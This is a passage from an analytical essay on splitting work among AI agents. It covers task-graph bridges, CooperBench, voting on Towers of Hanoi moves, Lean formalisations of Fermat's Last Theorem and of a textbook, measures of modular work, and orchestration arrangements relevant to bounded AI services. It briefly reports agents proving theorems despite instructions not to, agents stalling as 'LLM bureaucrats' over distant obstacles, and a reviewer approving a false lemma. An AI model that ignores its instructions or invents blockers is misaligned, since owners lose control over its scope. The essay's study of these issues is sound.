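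Cutting here also reduces rereading. Suppose each step adds one unit of text, which every later step rereads. A single agent taking all six steps rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units. If two agents take three steps each, each rereads 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 units of its own text, and the second also rereads the one-unit date at each of its steps, for a total of 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 units. Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never increases the amount of rereading if the whole graph is known beforehand. The proof does not cover the quality of the work.

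Suppose the speakers' replies also list their allergies, which the menu has to take into account. A second edge, from step 1 to step 5, then connects the two halves of the graph. Removing the edge between steps 3 and 4 no longer separates them, so that edge is not a bridge, but an orchestrator who doesn't know about the allergies will still think it is.

Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing methods for running teams and with their own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. They used two models from the summer of 2026, about a year newer than the strongest ones in Kim and colleagues' study. The figures are benchmark scores out of 100.

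| Tasks | Model | One agent | Three existing team methods | Cutting at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal work | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Terminal work | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Building a whole code repository | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Building a whole code repository | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
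| Research reports | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Research reports | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Everyday tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

The existing methods did worse than the single agent in all 12 comparisons on terminal and repository work, but better in nine of the 12 comparisons on research and everyday tasks. A year of progress in models therefore hasn't removed the difference between kinds of work. Cutting at predicted bridges avoided most of the loss on code but produced almost no gain there.

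The researchers examined finished runs and found that coding tasks had many long-range dependencies and few bridges. Their summary says subagents suit "sparse bridge-edge structures", which is confusing because the tasks that divided well had more bridges and fewer dependencies overall. The everyday tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges. Removing three bridges leaves four pieces, and teams of up to four agents did best. With a limit of six agents, the score on these tasks fell from 71.8 to 64.0, and the agents read nearly twice as much text.

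Nobody can see the true bridges until the run is over, so an orchestrator has to guess where they are. Yuan and colleagues found that cutting where no bridge exists was more closely linked to poor results than missing a real one. In one task, agents had to build the game Doom for an emulator, a program that imitates another kind of computer. The right build configuration depended on the emulator's memory layout, but the plan for dividing the work left out this link. One agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem, while another kept rebuilding and testing the game. They were stuck because neither was using a fact that the first step had already found.

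### Two agents with overlapping features

In those studies, an orchestrator or the agents themselves usually chose how to divide the work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fixed the division beforehand. Each of its 652 tasks involves adding two features to a real open-source program, with one feature assigned to each agent. The features are compatible but awkward to separate, because they usually affect the same code. For example, one agent changes how a program saves images while the other adds backups to the same saving process.

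Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. The two can message each other at any time. At the end, a program merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if everything passes.

Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

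Pairs of agents that could communicate had fewer conflicting edits than pairs that couldn't, but they didn't succeed significantly more often. The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. Those that sent a plan in their first message had conflicting edits in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one failed case, two agents agreed on exact line ranges but never discussed the values that their code had to share.

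Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and its partner couldn't check because it had no access to that agent's copy. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as a direct question that got no answer.

The division of work ignores Parnas's advice about where to put boundaries, but much of the loss comes from the agents' lack of skill at coordinating. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed to coordinate about half the time. Newer agents may be better at coordinating.

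That would help teams of agents, but not necessarily an owner who wants bounded subtasks. The human pairs had to work out what their partners intended and adapt to it. Agents that learned to do the same would work together well, but each would learn more and more about the whole job, and the owner would lose the separation that dividing the job was meant to provide.

### A million moves of the Towers of Hanoi

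The clearest success is Meyerson and colleagues' experiment with the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system asked several new agents separately and took the first answer to lead by three votes. Each agent received the position of every disk, the previous move and the rule for finding the next one. The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

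Without voting, an agent that picks the wrong move once in 500 tries would have effectively no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. If a move must lead by k votes to be chosen, the wrong move wins with a probability of about (0.002/0.998)ᵏ, assuming that the agents' errors are independent and the wrong votes all go to the same move.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
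|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500 | effectively 0 |
| 2 | 4 in a million | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8 in a billion | 99.2% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes errors about 500 times rarer, so reliability rises much faster than cost. This works only because the steps are so small that agents who choose the same next move give identical answers, which a program can count. A program couldn't count votes this way if each agent wrote a grant application, because two agents would almost never produce the same text.

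The puzzle is also completely sequential, since every move depends on the one before. So a strict order of steps isn't enough to explain why teams failed at Minecraft. The Hanoi agents didn't discuss anything, had no fixed budget to share, and started from a complete description of the situation. The people who set up the experiment also gave them the solution method, so it tested only whether they could carry out a plan.

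### Theorem statements as interfaces

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that in August 2026, dozens of agents running on its model Claude translated a simplified version of that proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians had expected this to take years, but the agents took 11 days, with only occasional human guidance on priorities. They proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean.

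A theorem's statement is nearly a perfect interface. It gives conditions and a conclusion, and anyone who needs the conclusion can use it without looking at the proof. For example, any valid proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even can replace any other without affecting work that relies on the result. Parnas tested the same property in software with his students' 1,024 combinations of modules. The statement can also be far shorter than the proof. One proof in the project ran to 7,300 lines, and other agents needed only the theorem's statement.

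Joining the parts is almost automatic too. The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which checked each proof using only the statements it relied on. Valid proofs of all the parts make a valid proof of the whole as long as no theorem depends on itself. J, the number of tests that Golatkar and colleagues count as necessary to rule out bad combinations of good parts, is therefore close to zero here. The team still recompiled everything as one project afterwards, and two independent checking programs accepted it.

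A statement is only a nearly perfect interface because it can be false, or true but useless for the next step, and no checker can detect this in advance. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents therefore usually reviewed each other's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that it held, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case. If nobody had noticed, an agent would have wasted hours trying to prove the lemma, but it could never have entered the finished proof.

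### Why the first attempts at Fermat failed

Good interfaces weren't enough to make the project work. Anthropic reports that in the first attempts the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University group whose members helped build Prove2Me, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. Excluding automatically generated text, the failed attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof.

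The agents succeeded after they moved to Prove2Me, which keeps a shared graph of all the statements. Each point is a theorem, and edges show which theorems its proof relies on. This changed the work in several ways:

- An agent could choose its next task by looking for an open statement, so it didn't need to remember how the project had reached that point.
- Statements and proofs were in separate files, so the computer could check one proof without processing all the others.
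- Every statement had a description in ordinary language, which helped agents find and reuse results.

The graph kept the project's memory outside any single agent. A fresh agent could start with one statement and the theorems available to prove it, much as a Hanoi agent started with the position of the disks. But the agents also rearranged part of the graph on the seventh day, and several times they replaced a hard statement with an easier one that served the same purpose. They often misjudged how hard a step would be. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took a little over two hours.

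Nobody has run the same project with the same model and only the graph removed. The successful attempt also used a new system for running the agents, so the graph may not be the only reason it succeeded. However, the account of why the first attempts failed matches what theorists of context would expect, since no agent could hold the state of such a large job in its own memory.

Each agent finished its task correctly, but working separately also made the combined result hard to read and maintain, which the checker didn't measure. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement from another file word for word, and that one basic lemma appeared in over 300 files. When the team updated Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Nobody had carried out what Baldwin and Clark call inversion,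 which turns a function found in many modules into one shared module.

### When the definitions are wrong

Another Lean project shows how much the Fermat agents gained from having one fixed statement at the top. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) translated a 500-page textbook on algebraic combinatorics into Lean. They first had one agent write all the definitions and statements and then supervise a separate prover for each theorem. This worked for short papers and single chapters, but the supervising agent couldn't keep track of anything longer.

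They then gave the agents a shared repository, independent reviewers and a list of open problems. About 30,000 agent runs on Claude 4.5 Opus completed all 340 target definitions and theorems in a week, for roughly $100,000. Only about 3,500 of those runs produced a change that the reviewers accepted and the system merged.

The main trouble came from definitions, which many parts share. Agents working on different chapters defined the same kind of object three times, but the definitions were equivalent, so this caused only extra work. Another concept, a procedure for rearranging tables of numbers that the textbook takes five pages to define, got two different definitions, both wrong. Agents proved the lemmas that held under these faulty definitions. When a lemma was false, they wrote comments and counterexamples, but none of them traced the problem to the definitions.

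Lean accepted those proofs because they were valid. It can check that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that the definition matches what the textbook's author meant. A wrong definition would have done less damage in the Fermat project, because the final statement uses only whole numbers and powers, and a valid proof of it proves the theorem even if definitions used along the way are wrong. A textbook has hundreds of results that people want to use individually, so hundreds of definitions have to be right.

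Gloeckle and colleagues also struggled to set the limits of each agent's responsibility. Under strict procedures for reporting obstacles, agents turned into "LLM bureaucrats" that documented why a distant problem prevented them from working. Under looser procedures, they took more initiative but duplicated code and ignored shared conventions. Some began proving difficult theorems that the textbook only mentions in passing, despite instructions not to. The researchers interrupted the run several times and started other agents to investigate what was blocking progress. Specifying an agent's output evidently doesn't keep it within its task unless something also checks what else it is doing.

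### How far the successes carry

The Hanoi and mathematical projects all had exact interfaces and a way to check small pieces without a person reading them, either by a vote or by a proof checker. They also had a plan known to lead to the goal, whether an algorithm, a published proof or a textbook. CooperBench's agents had automatic tests at the end, but nothing exact to agree on beforehand. The full specification in Chacón Sartori's experiment gave the agents something exact to agree on.

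Dividing the work improved financial analysis even without exact interfaces or proofs. The subtasks were closer to Thompson's pooled work, because no agent needed another's output. If the agent reading company filings misses something, the answer gets worse, but the news summary is still usable. In the Hanoi run, by contrast, a single wrong step would have ruined the result. Exactness therefore matters most when later work builds on earlier work, and loose instructions may be good enough when an orchestrator only has to collect findings. The team did much better than a single agent on financial questions, but its success rate was still only 63%.

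Some other work has the same features as a formal proof. A programmer can require that a function return every item from a list in ascending order, and a program can test this or even prove it. The wording matters, because if the programmer requires only that the result be in order, an empty list satisfies the requirement. It is easy to check that every link on a conference website works, but no one can write an equivalent test for whether visitors find the site welcoming. The part of a job that can be checked this way may therefore be much smaller than the part people can describe in words.

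Having a known plan is an even stricter condition. The Fermat agents invented many shortcuts, but they could follow a proof that mathematicians had already found and checked. A team trying to prove something new wouldn't know in advance which statements belonged in the graph. Someone would have to try an approach, see where it failed, and change many of the assignments together.

With automatic checking, an owner who wants to limit AI systems doesn't have to trust the worker's motives or competence, because a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. Few other kinds of work allow this. But the Fermat agents weren't doing bounded subtasks in the full sense, even though their work divided cleanly. They wrote and reviewed the statements as well as proving them, and on the last night several repeatedly checked the status of the final theorem, which one called "the campaign's goal". Anthropic had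 no need to hide this goal from them, and knowing what a lemma was for could help an agent choose which one to prove next.

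## How much valuable work is modular

The projects that AI agents divided best had exact interfaces, automatic checks and a plan that somebody already knew would work. Nobody has counted how much of the economy's work has those features. Drexler's proposal depends on a broader share, which is how much valuable work people could hand out as bounded subtasks, and no published study seems to have measured that either. Economists have measured related things, such as how many jobs could move abroad and which tasks language models could speed up.

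### What a measure would need

To say what share of valuable work is modular, a researcher has to choose a unit of work, a way to weight units by value, and a threshold above which two units count as interdependent. Suppose the conference takes 400 hours of work in six parts, and an analyst notes which parts depend on each other.

| Part of the work | Hours | Tied to |
|---|---|---|
| Theme, speakers and date | 60 | Grant application, hall, website |
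| Grant application | 60 | Theme, hall |
| Hall and sessions | 40 | Theme, grant application, catering |
| Website | 80 | Theme |
| Catering | 60 | Hall |
| Translating abstracts | 100 | Nothing |

If modular parts must have no ties, only the translation qualifies, which is one of the six parts but a quarter of the hours. If they can have one tie, the website and catering also qualify, raising the share to half the parts and 60% of the hours. Allowing two ties adds the grant application and raises the share to 75% of the hours, even though both of the application's ties are strong.

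The size of the parts matters even more. If the analyst merges the first three parts into one called "planning", the share of parts with at most one tie rises from three in six to three in four. If the analyst treats the whole conference as one part, it has no ties and all the work counts as modular. A modular share therefore means little without a limit on the size of the parts.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) calls choosing a task's granularity a prominent challenge. It points out that people do many tasks without being able to state the rules they follow. It also distinguishes the task, which an employer prescribes in advance, from what the worker does. Lists of official duties mostly record the prescribed part, so they would include "book a hall with 300 seats" but probably not "notice that the entrance has stairs".

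To weight tasks, most researchers start with O*NET, a US government database that divides about 900 occupations into some 18,000 tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, used O*NET's worker surveys to estimate each task's share of a job. They converted answers such as "daily" into occurrences per year, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 2,080 for those done hourly or more. They then divided each task's yearly count by the total for all the job's tasks.

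The median occupation has 19 tasks, but on average the top three take up about 31% of the work, so counting tasks without weighting them would be misleading. The choice of weight also matters, because software built on language models could speed up tasks that account for about 42% of employment but 52% of wages.

O*NET doesn't record how long a task takes, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that every occurrence within a job takes the same time. Suppose a secretary answers enquiries several times a day and revises the conference budget a few times a year. Their method counts 780 occurrences a year for the enquiries and four for the budget, so the budget counts as 0.5% of the job. They acknowledge that this may give too little weight to rare but long tasks. Planning and design are often such tasks, and they have many ties to other work, so a modular share based on these weights would probably be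 too high.

### Work that buyers already specify

Anyone who pays a stranger for a result has to describe it, so the amount of work bought this way is a proxy for the amount of modular work. However, the usual figures are counts of workers, not tasks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classed 7.4% of workers as independent contractors in their main job in July 2023. The freelancing platform Upwork reported that 38% of the workforce had freelanced that year, because it counted anyone who had done so at any time in the past twelve months.

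Both figures include people whose work isn't modular, such as a contractor who has worked in a client's office for years and knows the business as well as any employee. They also leave out modular work that employees do. A firm may keep a separable task in-house to protect a secret, or because finding and instructing an outsider would take longer than doing the task.

Outsourcing between firms is much larger. In the US national accounts, businesses' purchases from each other come to a little over two-fifths of gross output, which is roughly the total sales of all industries. These purchases include steel and electricity as well as engineering and legal advice. Using them to measure modular work also assumes that every contract marks a clean division, but Chrysler's windscreen wiper worked only after engineers at the two firms began telephoning each other daily. The figure is therefore too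 high as an estimate of work that needs only a short specification. But it also omits work that firms divide internally, so it isn't a reliable upper limit.

Estimates of how many jobs could be offshored come closer to measuring how much work could be separated. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder judged occupations mainly by whether the worker has to be near a particular place or particular people. He estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs could move abroad within a decade or two. Blinder and Alan Krueger later used a household survey to estimate the share in three ways. They asked workers how hard it would be for someone abroad to do their job, inferred the answer from workers' descriptions of their duties, and had professional coders judge each job. All three methods gave a share of about a quarter.

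This agreement is good evidence about location but little evidence about modularity, because Blinder and Krueger asked whether someone could do the job from abroad for the same employer and customers. An analyst in Bangalore who spends all day on video calls with colleagues in New York has an offshorable job that nobody could reduce to a brief. The estimates also leave out work that is separable but tied to a place, such as cutting hair. For desk work, which is what language models mostly do, the greater risk is that the estimates overstate the modular share.

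### The Remote Labor Index

AI agents have improved very quickly at work that clients commission with a written brief. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests them on 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files the freelancer received, and the work a human professional delivered. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

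The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The 41.3% score measures what agents can do with modular work, not how much remote work is modular. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with the client, such as tutoring, or work in a team, such as project management, so the remaining projects were self-contained before any agent tried them. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in the year to November 2026, but the projects were no more modular than before. The share of freelance work that the selection rules excluded would be better evidence of how much work is modular.

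The index supports one of the proposal's premises, that a worker can do a part well without knowing the whole goal. The median project took the human professional about 11.5 hours, and an agent can complete many such projects without knowing why the client wants an animation or what else the client is planning. However, the evaluation ends at delivery, so nobody checked whether the animation suited the rest of the client's advertising campaign. Problems caused by dividing work poorly often appear only when someone joins the parts.

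### What workers report about teamwork

O*NET also asks workers how important it is in their job to work with a group or team, and to coordinate or lead others. A researcher could treat occupations with low scores as modular. In 2023, Lee and Makridis built an index of coordination intensity from O*NET. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) cites this index in its account of the cost of passing work between people.

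These answers record contact between people, not dependence between tasks. Receptionists who cover different shifts may value teamwork highly, but their work is pooled, in Thompson's sense, because no work has to pass between them. A novelist reports little teamwork, but each chapter depends on all the others. Treating low teamwork scores as a sign of modular work would therefore misclassify both jobs.

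The novelist's case is likely to be common, because organisations have good reason to give one person work whose parts depend on each other. That person then has little need to coordinate with anyone, because the work was too hard to divide. Survey data on teamwork can therefore show how well the present division of labour keeps dependent tasks within one job, but not what would happen if someone divided the work further.

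### When the qualities of tasks multiply

The measures so far treat a job as a sum of tasks. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, instead assume that the qualities of the tasks multiply. The name comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which one weak link reduces the value of everything else. (The failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.)

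Suppose two jobs have ten tasks each, and the quality of the result is the product of the task qualities, where 1 is perfect. In the first job, every task has a quality of 0.95, so the result is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. In the second, nine tasks have a quality of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.60, so the result is about 0.55. The average task quality is about 0.95 in both jobs, but they need different improvements. In the second job, raising the weak task to 0.95 would lift the result to about 0.87, while perfecting one of the other nine would hardly change it.

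In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker also has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the examples of a manager freed from scheduling, who can prepare for a difficult negotiation, and a radiologist freed from routine triage, who can spend more time combining evidence into a diagnosis.

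An invented example shows how automation can be worthwhile only when several tasks are automated together, because the worker can then focus on the rest. A worker has eight hours for four essential tasks. Each task reaches a quality of 0.80 after two hours' work, 0.83 after two hours and forty minutes, and 0.95 after four hours. A machine can do any of the tasks, but only at a quality of 0.70.

| Tasks given to the machine | Worker's time on each remaining task | Quality of the result |
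|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 0.41 |
| One | 2 hours 40 minutes | 0.40 |
| Two | 4 hours | 0.44 |

The machine is worse than the worker at every task. Handing over one task makes the result slightly worse, but handing over two makes it better. An owner who tested bounded subtasks one at a time would stop after the first one made the result worse. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to separate tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

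The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives everyday examples of the same idea, such as a cook who follows most of a recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. He says that tasks like these are not separable. The value of each part does depend on the others, but that alone doesn't stop different workers from doing them. Restaurant kitchens divide recipes among several cooks. Similarly, a proof with one false lemma is worthless, but the Fermat agents could prove their lemmas separately.

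The right choice in one task can therefore be independent of the choices made in others, even when the tasks' qualities multiply. But because they multiply, a mistake in any part greatly reduces the value of the whole, so the owner needs good checks. This also explains how workers can finish many more tasks without producing much more of value, as studies of programmers who use AI have found.

The multiplication causes a deeper problem for measuring the modular share by value. If all ten tasks are essential, removing any one destroys the whole result, so each task is worth as much as the entire job, and adding up their values would count the job ten times. A researcher can divide the wages among the tasks instead, but that gives the modular share of cost, not of value. If nine of the tasks fit short specifications and the tenth doesn't, 90% of the cost might be modular while the whole result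 still depends on the tenth.

### Five steps in a row or five apart

Demirer and colleagues also account for the order of the work. In their model, a job is a sequence of steps, and a person has to check AI output before a human step can use it. When AI does several neighbouring steps, which they call an AI chain, each step feeds the next and the person checks only the final output. A data scientist might define a business question, have AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, then check the report and present it.

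Suppose a job has ten steps, five of which suit AI. Each step takes a person an hour. Instructing the AI and checking its output takes 20 minutes, whether it does one step or five. The AI gets each suitable step right 95% of the time, and the person repeats the request until the output passes.

| | Five suitable steps in a row | Five suitable steps scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers to check | 1 | 5 |
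| Expected time on the AI's steps | 26 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Time on the other five steps | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Total | 326 minutes | 405 minutes |

A chain of n steps takes 20/0.95ⁿ minutes. Longer chains fail more often, but each attempt still needs only one check. If the AI got each step right less than about 67% of the time, a chain of five steps would take longer than five separate checks. The chain's advantage also depends on checking being quick. If the person had to spend 20 minutes on each step inside the chain, the chain would take 129 minutes, longer than the scattered steps.

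Chaining can even give AI steps that a person does better. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, AI succeeds only 30% of the time at the middle of three steps. Choosing whichever worker takes less time overall for each step separately would leave the first two to a person and take 35.4 units of time. Giving all three steps to AI takes 15.6 units, because the person then makes only one fairly quick check per attempt. The use of AI for a step is therefore poor evidence that the step is a natural module, or that AI is good at it.

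### The fragmentation index

To compare whole jobs, Demirer and colleagues use a *fragmentation index*. The version they apply to data is

(m − k + r) / m

where m is the number of steps, k is the number that suit AI and r is the number of separate runs those steps form. In the ten-step example, the index is 0.6 when the five steps are in a row and 1.0 when they are scattered. An index of 0.6 means that the ten steps could become six tasks for a person, five done by hand and one to check.

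To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed data on which steps AI could do, which it did, and their order. For the first, they used human ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. For the second, they used a record, published by Anthropic in early 2025, of which O*NET tasks people did with Claude. O*NET lists tasks in no particular order, so they had GPT-5-mini put them in a likely order. They also studied 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had documented the order.

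Steps done by AI clustered together. Runs of consecutive AI steps averaged 1.45 steps in O*NET occupations and 1.16 in the documented processes, both longer than in randomly shuffled data. Among similar tasks in different occupations, a task was about five percentage points more likely to be done by AI if an adjacent task was too.

The evidence on fragmentation is mixed. In the documented processes, with the share of suitable steps held constant, a one-standard-deviation rise in the fragmentation index went with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In O*NET occupations, the estimated fall was 0.01 to 0.09, which Demirer and colleagues could not distinguish from zero.

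Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect shows up only where someone recorded the true order. That is plausible, but the documented processes came without any labels for AI, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the O*NET task with the most similar wording. Neighbouring steps often have similar wording, which could produce some of the clustering. Only 4% of those steps received a label showing AI use. The researchers also emphasise that these associations don't show that rearranging a job would change how much of it AI does.

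The fragmentation index records where the AI-suited steps are, not how interdependent the steps are. But it does count the handoffs between people and AI, each of which needs an interface. Two jobs with the same share of AI-suited work can therefore differ greatly in how much specifying and checking people have to do.

In the model, keeping AI tasks small also takes more human time. Suppose the five suitable steps are in a row, but the owner wants a person to check each one for safety. The AI part then takes 105 minutes of human time instead of 26, the same as if the steps were scattered. A firm that cares only about cost will remove the four intermediate checks. The chain is still a bounded subtask with one stated output, but it is five times as large, and people see less of what happens inside it.

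### Why the proxies give no range

These figures measure different things, so the lowest and highest can't be used as limits for the modular share. The 7.4% is a share of workers, the quarter is a share of jobs, the two-fifths is a share of sales, and the 41.3% is a success rate on selected projects. Most of them also overcount modular work in some ways and undercount it in others, so none is a safe minimum or maximum.

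The share of valuable work that is modular is not close to zero, since strangers complete large amounts of work from written briefs. It is not close to 100% either, at least if the parts are small, since even firms with detailed contracts sometimes have to talk to each other to work out the interfaces. The evidence doesn't favour any particular figure in between, and the premise that most valuable work splits into parts with short specifications remains untested.

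Researchers could measure directly how much paid work is modular, using a random sample of finished projects. Someone who knows each project would write briefs of limited length for its parts. Outsiders would do the parts from the briefs alone, and the client would combine the finished parts and compare the result with the original. Repeating this with parts that take an hour, a day and a month would show how much paid work can be divided into parts of each size and how much quality is lost.

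### Modular today and modular after a redesign

Even a perfect study of this kind would measure work as people organise it now. Some of that work could already be split up, but firms keep it together for other reasons. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board. A lower-paid worker could do it, but the lecture would have to wait while someone found and instructed that worker.

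Their theory of jobs explains such cases. A worker who does several tasks needs the skills for all of them, and the firm pays for all those skills even while the worker is using only some. Splitting the job reduces this waste but adds time for a hand-off. The cost of each job is its total skill multiplied by its total time, including any hand-off to the next worker. In their example, three tasks need 3, 1 and 2 units of skill and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. A hand-off takes 3 units of time after the first task and 0.5 after the second. The last column shows what would happen if both hand-offs took half as long.

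| How the firm divides the tasks | No hand-off time | Their hand-off times | Half those times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | 9 | 18.5 | 13.75 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 together | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Tasks 2 and 3 together | 15 | 24 | 19.5 |
| One job | 30 | 30 | 30 |

With the original hand-off times, the firm gives the first two tasks to one worker, and an observer might conclude that the tasks can't be separated. When hand-offs take half as long, three separate jobs are cheapest, although the tasks haven't changed.

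Hand-offs take little effort at what Demirer and colleagues call "natural seams", where the work has produced something self-contained, such as a finished design. People can create more seams by writing design rules, if they know the dependencies and the benefit justifies the effort. AI may also shorten hand-offs by summarising one worker's progress for the next. More work could therefore probably be made modular than is modular today, but nobody can say how much more without designing the new divisions and trying them.

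Firms often redesign jobs after they adopt AI. Gans describes a hospital where AI begins to read scans. The hospital could have one clinician both talk with other doctors and supervise the AI, or it could split these tasks into two jobs. He warns that a study that assumes the old job boundaries will miss much of what happens to workers. It would also misjudge how much work is modular, because the new jobs may have different interfaces.

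Such changes can come suddenly. In another of Demirer and colleagues' examples, a job has one easy step and one hard one, and AI quality is measured from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI until quality reaches 0.5, then gives AI only the easy step. At about 0.92, it gives AI both steps as a single chain. A survey would therefore find two separate tasks just below that point and a single larger one just above it.

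Demirer and colleagues don't predict whether AI will make human jobs broader or narrower, because AI reduces both the cost of hand-offs and the cost of keeping tasks together. When AI does all the tasks, one of the main reasons to divide them becomes much weaker, because a firm has to pay a person more for having several skills, while a general model costs about the same whichever of its skills a task uses. Drexler expects smaller specialised models to be cheaper, which would preserve part of the incentive to divide work. If he is wrong, firms could lose their commercial reason to divide work at the same time as people find ways to make much more of it modular.

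## What people must keep besides the goal

Even when a job splits well, somebody has to choose the parts, settle the conflicts between them and decide whether the combined result is good enough. The proposal that people keep the goal leaves open who does this. The three main possibilities limit AI systems to very different degrees.

### Three ways to share the work

Under *human integration*, people set the goal, divide the work and combine the results, while AI systems do only the separate parts. The conference organisers would write every brief themselves and catch clashes like the one over the foyer. Every AI task can then be a bounded subtask, provided the briefs are good enough.

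Under *AI orchestration*, people set the goal and an AI orchestrator does the rest. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes something close to this. He asked 16 agents to write a compiler from scratch and let them work on shared code "without active human intervention". After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. Even if the workers under an orchestrator have bounded tasks, the orchestrator's own task is the whole project.

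Under *plan approval*, an AI system proposes how to divide the work, people approve or change the plan, and other systems carry it out. Drexler's current framework works this way. The planning system produces a document and the others produce parts, so every AI task is nominally bounded.

| Arrangement | Who divides the work | Who joins the parts | Is every AI task bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human integration | People | People | Yes, if the briefs are adequate |
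| AI orchestration | AI | AI | No, because the orchestrator has the whole project |
| Plan approval | AI, with human approval | People or AI | Only while people do the joining or the plan needs no changes |

Firms mix these arrangements. In Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), people always set the overall goal, which the company calls a "north star", and they agree with the agents on who does what. Agents may then start other agents, and a few chosen ones may propose new projects. One team wanted to make it easier for customers to start using a product. Without being assigned the task, an agent suggested rewording some error messages, and more customers got through the process the following week. An agent that knew only its own brief would have had no reason to suggest this. Anthropic advises teams to give agents as much context as security allows, which is nearly the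 opposite of giving them bounded subtasks.

### Why dividing the work needs the whole goal

The argument that no orchestrator can do its job without knowing and pursuing the top-level goal has four steps.

1. Almost every division cuts through some ties. Whoever divides the work has to decide which ties matter least, and that depends on what the owner values. A society that mainly wants students to come would keep travel grants and registration fees in one task, while a society that mainly wants famous speakers might separate them.
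2. Finished parts can conflict even though each one meets its brief, as the lunch and the posters did, so the briefs can't settle which part should change.
3. The owner can't write down all the answers in advance, because many conflicts come from ties that nobody noticed. Whoever settles them has to reason from the goal and its trade-offs.
4. The work isn't finished until the parts fit together, so the orchestrator has to keep pursuing the goal through each setback.

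People can still give an orchestrator a deadline and a budget, and deny it access to anything outside the project. These limits are valuable because they give it less opportunity to gather resources, but they don't limit its scope.

The argument is strongest where both sides of a conflict are acceptable but the owner would care which one is kept, and weakest where the conflict has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values. For example, if two parts of a program use different units of length, an orchestrator can convert one into the other without knowing what the program is for.

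### Planning as a service

A defender of bounded services can reply that a planner may know the goal without being in charge of pursuing it. An architect learns what a family wants, delivers the drawings and leaves. An AI planner could deliver a set of briefs and interfaces by a fixed date, with no power to start any of the work. This fits Drexler's looser definition of a bounded service. The reply works well against the first step of the argument but less well against the other three, because the builders may discover a problem, such as a drain where the kitchen should go, after the architect has left.

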